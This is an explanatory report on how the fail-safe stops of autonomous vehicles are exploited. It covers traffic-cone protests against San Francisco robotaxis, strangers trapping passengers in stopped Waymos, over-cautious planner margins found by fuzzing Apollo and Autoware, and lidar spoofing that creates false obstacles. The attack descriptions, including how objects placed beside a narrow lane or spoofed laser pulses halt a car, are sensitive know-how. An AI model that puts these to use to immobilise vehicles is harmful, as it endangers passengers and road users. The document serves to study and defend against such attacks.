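# How fail-safe stops in autonomous systems are exploited to disrupt them

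## What is a fail-safe halt, and how can it be turned against the system?

Many autonomous systems, including driverless taxis, factory robots, chemical plants, AI chatbots and stock exchanges, stop when they detect danger or cannot tell whether it is safe to continue. The stop protects people, but it also lets anyone who can produce the right signal disable the system. In San Francisco in 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel stopped a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood, a method that requires no hacking and does not damage the car. KQED reported that the car would stay frozen until someone removed the cone.

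A fail-safe halt is a default stop, refusal or shutdown that a system enters when it detects danger or cannot tell whether it is safe to go on. Designers include uncertainty as a trigger because a car that braked only for confirmed dangers would drive into any hazard it failed to recognise. But this also makes the system easier to fool, since uncertainty is fairly easy to create.

### Why designers choose the stop

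For many machines, stopping is the least dangerous thing they can do without further judgement. A car that has lost a sensor may be unable to pick a safe path through traffic, but it can still brake. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a design in which closed brakes are the braking system's fail-safe state, so a power failure can bring the vehicle to a standstill. In describing what the standstill achieves, the paper distinguishes a "safe state", in which the vehicle still meets its safety goal, from a "risk minimal state", in which it can only limit the harm. In its example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the boundary between the two states depends on distance and speed.

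Companies also have a commercial reason to favor caution. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *Too Afraid to Drive* that companies will make their vehicles as cautious as possible, because a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits, ruin a reputation and get a business suspended or sold. This fits the incentives, since a crash makes the news everywhere, while an unnecessary stop mostly affects the people stuck behind the vehicle.

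An aircraft cannot safely stop or shut down in flight, so designers duplicate engines, computers and controls to keep it flying until it can land. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. A false alarm can still force the aircraft to divert, but it cannot make it stop in mid-air.

Designers must also decide what a system does when it cannot complete a check. If the badge reader on a server-room door loses contact with its database, the door usually stays locked. This is called failing closed, which means blocking the action, and it lets someone who cuts the connection lock out the staff. The magnetic lock on a fire exit fails open, releasing the door when the power goes out, so someone who cuts the power can get in. Neither design is always the safe choice. A fail-safe halt is a form of failing closed, so it exposes the system to denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable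 instead of stealing from it or taking it over.

### The four parts of a halt

Every halt has a trigger, a decision to stop, a stopped state and a release. An attacker can exploit any of them.

The trigger is the signal or condition that makes the system halt. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the car industry as J3016, describes a harmless trigger. A driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant, a staff member who advises the vehicle from a distance, looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. The stop was a false positive, a halt when there was no danger of the kind the halt is meant for. False positives are possible because sensors measure properties such as size, distance or heat rather than danger itself, and a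 chatbot's filter similarly reacts to words. Anything that produces the same reading will trigger the halt, whether or not it could hurt anyone.

The decision to stop can be wrong even when the sensors are right. Wan and colleagues studied how open-source driving software plans its next move. One routine adds a safety margin around each detected obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining gap is narrower than the car. An object standing off the road can therefore stop the car permanently, even when it is correctly detected and not in the way. Better cameras would not prevent this, because the attacker exploits the safety margin, which exists to keep the car from scraping things.

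An attacker exploiting the stopped state cares about where the system stops and for how long. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses municipal reports and public records to show that stopped driverless cars have obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency responses and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians. None of those incidents needed an attacker. An attacker who can choose when a car stops can also choose where, such as the highway ramps and roads in front of fire stations that Wan and colleagues mention.

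How long a halt lasts depends on how quickly the car can be released. Placing a cone takes seconds, but someone has to travel to the car to remove it. San Francisco activists told Mission Local that this took about ten minutes when the companies were quick. Remote help is faster when it works, but it can fail. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking its road. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team had to drive out. The trip ran more than ten minutes late.

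Rules can also slow the release. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, requires the car to go directly to its stopped condition when it recognises misuse or damage. The car may leave that condition once a driver has switched it to manual and drives it, so recognised misuse alone can leave it stopped until a driver arrives. The rules allow a faster release after a brief positioning error that only makes the car appear to have left its permitted area. In that case, the trip can continue as soon as the system confirms that the car is where it should be.

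Restarting too early is also dangerous. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how vehicles resume driving after such stops, warns that a car may confuse other drivers if it moves off when they expect it to stay put. Operators are right to check carefully before releasing a car, but the checks also prolong the disruption, which helps whoever caused it.

### The minimal risk condition and the argument for a floor

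SAE International defines a minimal risk condition for automated vehicles as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the driving system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 automation, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition on its own. Under a note to the definition, the vehicle may leave the traffic lane, return to its depot, or simply stop in its current path.

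Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has long worked on these definitions, thinks this leaves too much open. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given all its constraints, including the faults of its driving system. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the constraints of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not those of the driving system.

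Smith considers three cases. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. In the third case, the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to see whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the car still runs and the shoulder is still there. Smith therefore says the driving system has failed, though he adds that such a failure does not necessarily deserve condemnation.

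From this he derives a minimum requirement that a vehicle unable to finish its trip should stop outside any active travel lane, unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than its driving system prevents it. Without this requirement, he argues, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system manages to reach, then every system that reliably stops has reached it, however badly designed, and level 3 disappears as a category.

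Smith concedes that the proposal's weak point is the distinction between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. It is unclear, for instance, whether a brake actuator belongs to the driving system, and the question is harder for cars designed for automation from the start. He replies that J3016 already relies on such a distinction elsewhere. That seems enough to defend the proposal as a definition, although regulators would still face some cases that are hard to classify.

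Other work supports the premise, if not the exact remedy. *Automated vehicles* notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and that a car that has done so has strong reason to rejoin traffic or move to the shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes more generally that stopping does not necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level. Smith repeated his call in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after a San Francisco power cut left robotaxis standing in intersections and live lanes. He wrote that a system is arguably level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

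Regulators have not yet adopted the floor. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July circulated a draft regulation on automated driving, No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. Its drafters use the term "mitigated" rather than "minimal" risk condition. Smith regrets the change, although the new word at least does not suggest that the risk is as low as it could be. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed guidance lists stopping in lane among the possible end states, along with the shoulder and the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting duties, points out that the regulation neither defines an unsafe stop location nor requires manufacturers to report one. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters removed provisions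 about the chosen stop location from the guidance in July and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision to the next phase. China has gone somewhat further. Its mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires even level 3 systems to be able to change lanes on the way to a minimal risk condition, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

A car that someone has tricked into stopping in a live lane may therefore have complied with the rules. A minimum requirement that the car first get out of the way would not prevent the trick, but it would make many such halts less disruptive for everyone else on the road. It would help least where the trigger takes away the car's ability to move. The coned robotaxi seems to be one of those cases. As in the deer strike, the car still runs and the kerb may well be free, but the driving system cannot continue.

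### Four ways to cause a halt

People cause halts in four different ways. The grouping is original here and has no standing in the literature.

One way to trigger a halt is to create a real hazard, by stepping in front of a robotaxi or parking across its path. Wan and colleagues exclude this case from their search for flaws because a car should stop for an obstacle directly ahead.

Another way to exploit a fail-safe halt is to imitate a hazard, so that the system stops for something harmless. Most of what researchers call semantic denial of service takes this form. Wan and colleagues use the term for attacks on a car's driving decisions, but it also covers any denial of service that exploits what an input appears to mean rather than flooding or crashing the system.

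Someone can also send a genuine stop command without the authority to do so. Machines have emergency-stop buttons, and fleets of vehicles have remote ones. A British paper for the UN working group, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, describes "remote termination", which disables a vehicle's automated driving until someone rescinds the order. The system works as designed when it obeys such a command, even if the sender had no right to give it. Authority is harder to judge on the street, where people direct traffic with gestures and shouts, and Tandon and colleagues find that current safety approaches lack ways of interpreting human authority.

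The last way is to cut off something the system needs to continue, such as power, positioning or a data link. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk manoeuvre*, an entry in a European glossary, gives the example of a remotely operated vehicle that begins its stopping manoeuvre when the communication link falls below a minimum quality. An attacker who degrades the link can therefore stop the vehicle without putting anything in front of its sensors.

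The cone is hard to place in these groups. It is a real object where none should be, which makes it something of a real hazard, but it is probably better classed as an imitation because there are no roadworks and nobody is in danger. The distinctions matter mainly for defence, since getting better at recognising empty bags doesn't protect a car against a forged command or a lost signal.

### Who causes halts, and when a fault becomes a security fault

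The person who causes a halt may be an attacker who wants to damage the operator or the city. Wan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a rival company, or could have political or financial motives. A protester wants people to notice the halt. Safe Street Rebel objected to San Francisco's use as a testing ground, and it timed its campaign to a vote by the state's utilities commission on expanding the service. Pranksters want amusement, and they can be hard to tell apart from protesters. Fortune (2023) called the same campaign a "viral prank", and the group said in its own video that coning was "really fun and anyone can do it". The group also told viewers to make sure the car was empty, which separates the campaign from harassment, because a harasser stops the car to get at the person inside.

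Bystanders can also hold up a vehicle without meaning any harm. Whoever put out the cones in the Waymo video was presumably just marking off a piece of road. Human drivers have also learned that they can pull out ahead of a cautious robotaxi at a stop sign, and Wan and colleagues cite company complaints of such "bullying". It would be odd to call those drivers attackers, although they exploit the same caution.

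A car's sensors register an object the same way whoever put it there, so the same halt can be a safety fault or a security fault. If the wind blows a cardboard box to the roadside and a car stops for it unnecessarily, safety engineers will ask how often this happens and how much harm it does. If somebody puts the box there on purpose, the software flaw is the same, but the estimate of how often it happens is worthless. Wan and colleagues separate the two kinds of fault by what an attacker can control. They treat weather and the position of buildings as safety matters, and boxes, bicycles and other vehicles as security matters, because a person can use them to cause the stop more often and in a worse place than chance would. A false positive that occurs once in a million miles may be tolerable as an accident, but it is much less so once someone has learned how to produce it on demand outside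 a fire station.

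## How have people stopped robotaxis on purpose?

### The cone protests of 2023

Safe Street Rebel discovered its method by chance, according to a member quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023). A few members were out walking one night when they saw a driverless car with a cone on its hood, apparently disabled. They couldn't tell whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there to mark a car that had already broken down, so they tried it themselves and found that a cone did stop a car.

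The group's members were anonymous, and quite a few worked in technology. They opposed the dominance of cars in general, not only driverless ones. Mission Local (2023), whose reporter followed them for a night of coning, traces the group to a 2021 dispute over opening a road called the Great Highway to cars. The group later put up about two dozen signs to help people find inconspicuous bus stops.

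In July 2023 the activists were trying to influence the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that licenses passenger services. It was about to vote on whether Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, could run paid robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a video in which the group argued that the cars blocked buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic. An organiser told KQED, in *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, that they also just thought stopping cars with cones made "a funny image that could captivate people".

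The group wanted to embarrass the companies without causing gridlock, so it set itself rules. Members avoided stopping cars at bus stops or in the middle of intersections, and said they never took cones that were marking real hazards. They also tried to leave occupied cars alone, but dark windows made passengers hard to see. When they approached one Waymo, a woman inside swore at them, and after that they agreed to call "clear" before placing a cone.

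Nobody outside the companies seems to know exactly why the cone worked. The group suspected that it partly blocked the lidar, the laser sensor on the roof. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency. Waymo told the outlet that "this understanding of how AVs operate" was incorrect but gave no other explanation, and neither company answered when KQED asked. The software may also have detected an obstacle touching the car and been unable to plan a path around it, which would fit what Wan and colleagues found about safety margins in open-source driving software. These explanations call for different repairs. Moving a sensor might fix a blocked view, but it wouldn't change software that treats every cone as a roadworks sign.

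Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023) reported that removing the cone or rebooting the system could release the car.

The counts come mostly from the activists. KQED credited the group with dozens of conings over a few months. Members told Mission Local that they stopped about ten vehicles on their best night, sometimes stopping the same Cruise car more than once, and the reporter saw them stop three. Cruise told Taylor that the pranksters had little impact on its fleet, which is plausible. That summer Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at any time, and Cruise ran about 300 at night, so ten stops would have affected at most one car in forty. If each stop had lasted half an hour, the two companies together would have lost five hours of driving. The protest was far more effective as publicity than as disruption. One of the group's posts drew 4.6 million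 views, and about 35 media outlets asked for interviews.

Waymo called the conings vandalism and said it would report any interference with its cars to law enforcement. Cruise warned that the conings could cause congestion. San Francisco's transport agency said it would not endorse anything that might put more disabled robotaxis on the streets, but it repeated its own complaints about robotaxis in the same message.

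The commission did not publicly respond to the cones, as far as the coverage shows. It postponed its July vote at one commissioner's request, without giving a reason, according to ABC7 News' *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco*. One person ABC7 interviewed blamed the delay on the companies' failure to supply enough data. The commission approved the expansion three to one on 10 August. The group promised "more cones" in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced, but by the end of the month Cruise told Electrek that incidents had fallen significantly. Neither company would say how many there had been since the vote.

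It is unclear whether a cone would still stop a robotaxi, and no public test appears to have settled the question. Cruise is absent from the state's lists of reporting operators after August 2024, and Waymo has had three years to change its software. Engineers could teach a car to recognise a prank cone, but the later incidents mostly involve people getting in the car's way. These are harder to prevent because the car has to stop for a person whatever their motives.

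### Passengers in blocked cars

Since early 2024, riders have reported several incidents in which strangers stopped a Waymo or kept it from leaving with people inside. That February, Robert Moreno and his husband sat in a Waymo in San Francisco while a person outside tried to cover its sensors (Pena, 2024, *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). In July, a man carrying a grocery bag stood in front of an occupied Waymo at about 1 a.m., banged on the hood and shouted at it to give him "something to work with". San Francisco police said he later beat a bystander who had told him to let the car go (The Star, 2024, *Man brutally beats bystander after standoff with driverless car, US cops say*).

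In the best-known case from that year, a man stood in front of a Waymo at a red light on Mission Street. The passenger was Amina Green, a San Francisco technologist and writer. The man left and came back with a friend, and they blocked the car and demanded her phone number while she filmed them and asked them to move. She told KQED that the exchange lasted a few minutes and that the car's display showed a message that help would come shortly.

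The car stayed where it was even after the men finally moved. It drove on only after Green pressed the support button and spoke to Waymo's staff, who asked whether she was all right and whether she wanted the police. A human driver would have pulled away as soon as the road was clear, but this car seems to have needed either a person's help or more time, and a harasser could have used that delay to return.

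In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home in a Waymo after a night out in San Francisco when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them, Erin Griffith reported in The New York Times that March. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers didn't think it was safe to run, because he was also trying the locked doors.

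They called the emergency number and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. They could not climb into the driver's seat and drive away because the software does not let riders take over. The attack lasted about six minutes, until the man, distracted by bystanders cheering him on, wandered away and the car drove off. A police report supported Fulop's account. He stopped using Waymo for a time, and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

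In a similar incident four months later, on 9 May, two men stopped Sherman Watson's Waymo in the city's Marina district, and it remained immobilised after one of them grabbed the bumper, according to *Incident 1599* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car while the men smashed the windows and climbed on top. The ordeal lasted about ten minutes, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). Watson, who was in the front passenger seat when the windshield shattered, reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

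Fulop's and Watson's accounts suggest that support staff were following a policy rather than making a one-off mistake. They also weaken the assurance that locked doors keep passengers safe. Fulop believed his attacker would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of switching between them, and in Watson's case the glass did break. After Green's video appeared, Gazetteer SF wrote that it could not find any report of a robotaxi passenger being violently assaulted or robbed. That claim is harder to make now, even if nobody has reported a serious physical injury from these attacks.

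Some riders nevertheless felt safer than they would have with a human driver. Green said she had felt "like a sitting duck", but she preferred Waymo to ride-hailing services, where drivers had watched YouTube while driving or otherwise made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, told Griffith that five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He thought a driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet, and he was glad the car's cameras were recording.

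These judgements don't really conflict with Fulop's. Green and Sorman-Nilsson were comparing the whole ride with and without a driver, including any risk from the driver, while Fulop was asking what happens in the few minutes when a driver would be most useful. Sorman-Nilsson may also be too reassured by the cameras, since Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the footage of the attack on him, saying he had no proper legal justification for requesting it. Police classed the incident as "malicious mischief", and Barmann says they could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

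Waymo described Fulop's case as very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence", and said its staff had stayed on the phone throughout. In 2024, when it was providing about 100,000 rides a week, it had called incidents like Green's "exceedingly rare". Such incidents may well be rare. Waymo carried out 15 million trips in 2025, so even if a hundred riders had gone through something like Fulop's six minutes that year, that would be only one trip in 150,000. But this rate is averaged over all trips, most of them presumably uneventful daytime journeys, so it isn't much use for estimating the risk to someone leaving a bar at midnight.

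### Burned cars in Los Angeles and a game with a Cybercab

People can also easily destroy a robotaxi, because it will not push through them to escape. Mollman (2024) reported that during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, a crowd surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside, which burned it out. In July 2026, police in East Hollywood arrested a man who had climbed onto a stopped Waymo at a busy intersection. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) describes him pulling pieces off the lidar while traffic drove around him. Such damage probably makes the stop longer, because a car without its main sensors can't drive on once the attacker leaves.

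The largest episode came in June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. People covered Waymo cars in graffiti and set some on fire, and the company withdrew its service from the affected part of the city. Waymo declined to tell Fortune (2025) how much the damage cost, but analysts estimate that each of its Jaguars, including sensors, costs between $150,000 and $200,000. A single burned car therefore cost far more than all of Safe Street Rebel's conings probably did on the group's most successful night.

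It isn't obvious how much the fail-safe halt contributed to this, since people burn parked cars too. Pulling the cars out was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a crowd that could reach only a few vehicles ended the service for everybody in the area. Green had suggested a milder version of this response to KQED, saying that Waymo could steer its cars away from parts of San Francisco where people often run into the street. This would reduce the number of blocked cars, but it would also give the people who live there worse service.

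Carscoops' *PSA* describes a clip from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no pedals or steering wheel. He then runs alongside the car and tries much the same thing again. The car stops each time. The main danger in the clip is to other people. A Jeep gets caught behind the Cybercab and changes lanes to pass, and Carscoops points out that a less attentive driver might have crashed.

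As far as anyone can tell, the man was testing the car for fun, and it stopped when it should. But an investment firm's account posted the clip and called people who stop cars on purpose a "huge issue" for Tesla, suggesting that being unable to escape an attacker was probably a design flaw. A single clip can't establish how common the behaviour is, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to Waymo. Passengers in a Cybercab would have no controls, so they couldn't drive even if the software allowed it.

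### How often people block the cars

Neither regulators nor the companies appear to have published a count of deliberate obstructions. In June 2023, according to ABC7, representatives of Cruise and Waymo could not even give the CPUC data on how often their cars entered a minimal risk condition for any reason.

The commission has since tried to close part of this gap. Its staff first proposed that operators report every minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, objected that many of these stops do not indicate a safety problem, and asked to report only the cars that someone had to retrieve in person. San Francisco's transport agencies wanted broader reporting, and suggested that even a record of every call for remote assistance could help.

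The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) created a category called a "stoppage event", in which a car has stopped, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays there for a set time. Operators must include stops of 30 seconds or more in their fleet-wide figures and describe each stop of two minutes or more individually. A car that is yielding to another road user does not count as stopped.

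This definition fits accidental breakdowns much better than harassment. A car stopped with a cone would qualify, because someone has to remove the cone. Fulop's six-minute stop probably would not, since the car drove off by itself once the man had moved away, and an operator could argue that it had been yielding to a pedestrian. Green's case might count, because her car stayed put after the men left, and time is counted from when the car first stops, even if that stop was routine. So two similar incidents could be classified differently, depending on how readily the software resumed driving.

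For the stops that do qualify, the decision sets the minimum details that operators must report, including where the car stood, whether it blocked a traffic lane or a fire station, whether a passenger was aboard, and how long staff took to arrive, but not what caused the stop. Operators must separately report claims of harassment and assault, so some of these attacks may appear there, but the required details don't show whether the person also stopped the car. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page notes that Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports. The commission posts redacted versions submitted by operators while it reviews their confidentiality claims, and some of the claims listed as under review concern reports from 2022.

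The remaining evidence is a set of anecdotes, most of them from San Francisco and nearly all about Waymo. They are good evidence that people can stop a robotaxi on purpose, since one well-documented case is enough to establish a weakness of this kind. Several unconnected people with no special equipment have held a robotaxi in place for five to ten minutes, and on at least two occasions the company declined to move the car when passengers asked.

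These anecdotes can't show how often people stop robotaxis on purpose or whether it is becoming more common. Waymo tripled its annual trips in 2025, so the number of incidents would have risen even if the risk on each trip had stayed the same. Reporting is also patchy. Green's case became known because she posted a video, while the press took more than two months to report Watson's, which was far more violent. Other cases have presumably never been reported. There is no fair comparison with ordinary taxis either, whose drivers also face robbery and assault but can at least try to drive off.

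### Should the car drive away from an attacker?

Waymo's cars stop when a person is close, and its staff would not override this for either Fulop or Watson. "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," Fulop told Griffith. A taxi driver would have driven away. SFist, a San Francisco news site, asked whether the car should have recognised the danger and driven away from the attacker, even at the risk of hitting him or a pedestrian.

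The Autopian, a car magazine, framed this as a legal puzzle, because the law has standards for what a frightened human may do in self-defence and it isn't clear that anyone can reasonably apply them to a machine. A robotaxi has no life of its own to protect, so it is probably closer to a driver defending passengers. Even then, somebody has to decide whether the threat is serious enough. If the software decides, the company has in effect settled in advance when its cars may risk hitting someone. A remote assistant would have to judge an attacker's intentions through cameras, within seconds, and answer for any mistake.

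There are good reasons for a blocked car to stay put, even with passengers trapped inside. A man shouting at a car may be dangerous, drunk, or trying to warn the passengers about something. In Watson's case, one of the attackers was holding the bumper and could have been dragged if the car had moved. In Fulop's case, bystanders had gathered and might also have been in the car's path. Most of the people who blocked these cars lost interest within minutes, whereas someone who is run over may not recover. And if a car will push through people it classes as hostile, someone can try to make it move at the wrong moment, which could be worse than making it stop.

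But a stopped car can sometimes move without running someone over. Waymo's refusal, as Griffith reports it, applied whenever a person was standing nearby, even if they weren't directly in the way. Fulop's attacker spent at least part of the six minutes at the side windows. If the road ahead was clear then, a remote assistant could perhaps have sent the car forward slowly with only a small risk of touching him. Letting assistants do this would have helped Green little, because two men were standing directly in front of her, and it probably wouldn't have helped Sorman-Nilsson at all, because the car was surrounded. The company would also have to accept that a car might occasionally run over someone's foot.

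Waymo already has to judge how close a person can safely be to a moving car, and it has apparently been adjusting that judgement. SFist reports that its software has become somewhat more assertive since the cars first appeared in San Francisco, though they remain very cautious around crosswalks. Police can also clear a path for a blocked car. Gizmodo describes an officer moving people aside so that a Waymo surrounded by a crowd in the city could leave, though a bystander noticed the car still hesitating because people were so close. With police help, the car doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, but the police have to arrive in time, and in Fulop's case they came only after the car had gone.

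California's regulator has started asking about passenger safety. Its staff requested more information while reviewing a Waymo application, and on 15 May, six days after the attack on Watson, the company submitted procedures on rider safety during "operational disruptions" (CPUC, 2026). It is not clear whether that phrase covers an attacker smashing the windshield.

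## Can harmless objects or false sensor signals make a self-driving car stop?

Researchers have made self-driving software stop on a clear road by leaving cardboard boxes beside the lane, or by using lasers, mirrors or projected images to make an obstacle seem to appear. Much of this work used open-source software because robotaxi companies keep theirs secret. It therefore shows what kinds of mistake are possible more clearly than which cars on the road would make them.

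### How the software decides to stop

A self-driving car's perception software turns camera, radar and lidar readings into a list of objects with positions and sizes, which the planner uses to decide how to drive. Wan and colleagues describe three layers of planning common in the industry. Route planning chooses the roads. Behavioural planning makes decisions such as whether to keep going, change lanes or stop at a junction. Local planning turns each decision into an exact path.

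A self-driving car can stop for an object off the road because of a safety margin in its behavioural planner. Wan and colleagues (2022) were the first to search systematically for such overly cautious rules and treat them as security flaws. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for perception errors or for planners that drove too aggressively.

The study assumes a fairly weak attacker, who can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as a parked bicycle, a cardboard box, a pedestrian on the pavement or a car that obeys the traffic laws. The attacker can't hack the car, tamper with its sensors or block its path. The researchers' testing tool, PlanFuzz, however, needs the planner's source code, because they designed it to help developers find flaws before releasing a car. They tested it on Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu develops, and on Autoware. Both are open source, so an attacker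 could read the code as well.

### What counts as an unnecessary stop

An unnecessary stop is harder for a testing program to recognise than a crash, because stopping is often the right thing to do. Wan and colleagues solved this by writing "planning invariants", rules for when the car should not stop. Each rule covers one driving situation and specifies what the car should do as long as the surrounding objects stay within set limits on position and movement. The rule for following a lane, for example, requires the car to keep going if all stationary objects are completely outside the lane, other vehicles are behind it or in other lanes, and pedestrians are off the road and not heading towards it. The team wrote rules for eight situations, including lane changes, several kinds of junction and parking.

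These invariants involve some judgement, and they are more convincing for boxes and parked bicycles than for people. A cardboard box beside the road won't move into it on its own, so a car that doesn't pass it is clearly too cautious. But a person standing next to a crossing might step out, and a careful human driver could well wait, at least for a while.

PlanFuzz starts from simulated drives in which the car behaves normally. It adds objects at random, moves any that break the rule to a permitted position, and runs the planner. If the planner still decides to keep going, PlanFuzz measures how close it came to stopping by comparing values inside the code with the thresholds that would have changed the decision. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. This measure guides the search because the planner's output is only "go" or "stop",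 which doesn't show how close an arrangement came to causing a stop. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. It took about four and a half times as long with random sampling instead of this guidance, and a general-purpose testing tool found nothing in 24 hours.

### Nine flaws and an empty lane

The team tested three planners, two from different versions of Apollo and one from Autoware, and found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were also present in version 6.0, the newest at the time.

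Apollo's software kept a safety margin of 0.4 metres around each stationary object and used a car width of 2.11 metres. An urban lane can be as narrow as 2.7 metres, so the margins around objects just outside both edges could leave only 1.9 metres for the car. The software then treated the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car had no other lane to use, so it stayed where it was.

Apollo's mistake was to treat a reasonable clearance of 0.4 metres on each side as a strict minimum on every road. With that margin, the car needs 2.91 metres between two objects. A typical highway lane is 3.6 metres wide, so the problem would never appear there. In the narrow lane, the car would have had almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side, and most human drivers would slow down and drive through.

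Autoware had a similar flaw, although its code is quite different. Its margin was three times as wide, so the flaw affected wider roads too. In a simulation of the full Autoware system, the car stopped before two boxes that were well off the road and had not moved half an hour later. The researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move. They also drove a real car by hand past a box and a trash can beside a marked lane in a parking lot, then ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. It detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, although no car braked by itself in this test.

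Some of the other flaws arose because Apollo misjudged what other road users were about to do. At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier. It also waited for bicycles parked off the road, and because they never moved, the car waited forever. Apollo could also give up a lane change because a car was following it in its own lane, and brake for a pedestrian who had just left the crossing.

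Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error that a patch could fix. The others came from cautious thresholds or crude guesses about intentions. Wan and colleagues warn that relaxing these could make the car less safe, since developers may have tuned them for good reason. They suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, because a slower car needs less room, and trying to detect suspicious arrangements of objects. Adjusting the margin seems more promising for the narrow lane, where the car could creep past the boxes. It wouldn't help with the parked bicycles, because the car would still wait for them to go first. Detecting suspicious arrangements sounds difficult, since people often leave boxes and bins by the road.

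### False obstacles from lasers

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. An attacker can make the sensor record points where there is nothing by firing other pulses at it at the right moments. This is called spoofing. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues studied whether spoofing could make Apollo detect an obstacle just in front of the car.

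The team could inject false points, but at first Apollo's object detector, a neural network, did not recognise any of the patterns they tried as an obstacle. They then used their knowledge of the network to calculate which patterns would fool it. When they added these patterns to real lidar recordings from a street in California, using as many points as their equipment could reliably inject, they produced a false obstacle about 75 percent of the time. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake to a stop and kept a car waiting at a red light from moving when the light turned green.

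This success rate applies to recorded data, not to cars on the road. The attack also required detailed inside knowledge of the detector, and the team had not shown that they could aim a laser at a moving car precisely enough. The simulator did not model the physics of driving. It showed the car going from 43 km/h to zero within a second, a faster stop than most road cars can make.

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues published *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their survey found that earlier physical tests had reached at most 5 km/h, and that none had targeted a vehicle controlled by driving software. They built a roadside device that finds a lidar with an infrared camera and keeps a laser pointed at it. They used it to make a false wall appear in the lidar data of a car travelling at 60 km/h. They then tried it on a small test vehicle driven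 by Autoware software at 15 km/h on a private road. The vehicle stopped before the false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. The paper's headline success rate of at least 96 percent is for a different attack, which hides real objects and can cause a crash.

But the false wall worked only on an older type of lidar, whose pulses follow a predictable pattern. Many newer lidars vary the timing at random, which Sato and colleagues say defeats the attack. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, also call it impractical against newer sensors. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, a 2026 paper on lidar malware, adds that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles. The roadside device shows that this can be done, but with specialised equipment and on a straight, flat road. The 2019 finding therefore still holds for vehicles with older sensors, but it is much weaker evidence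 of a risk to vehicles with newer ones.

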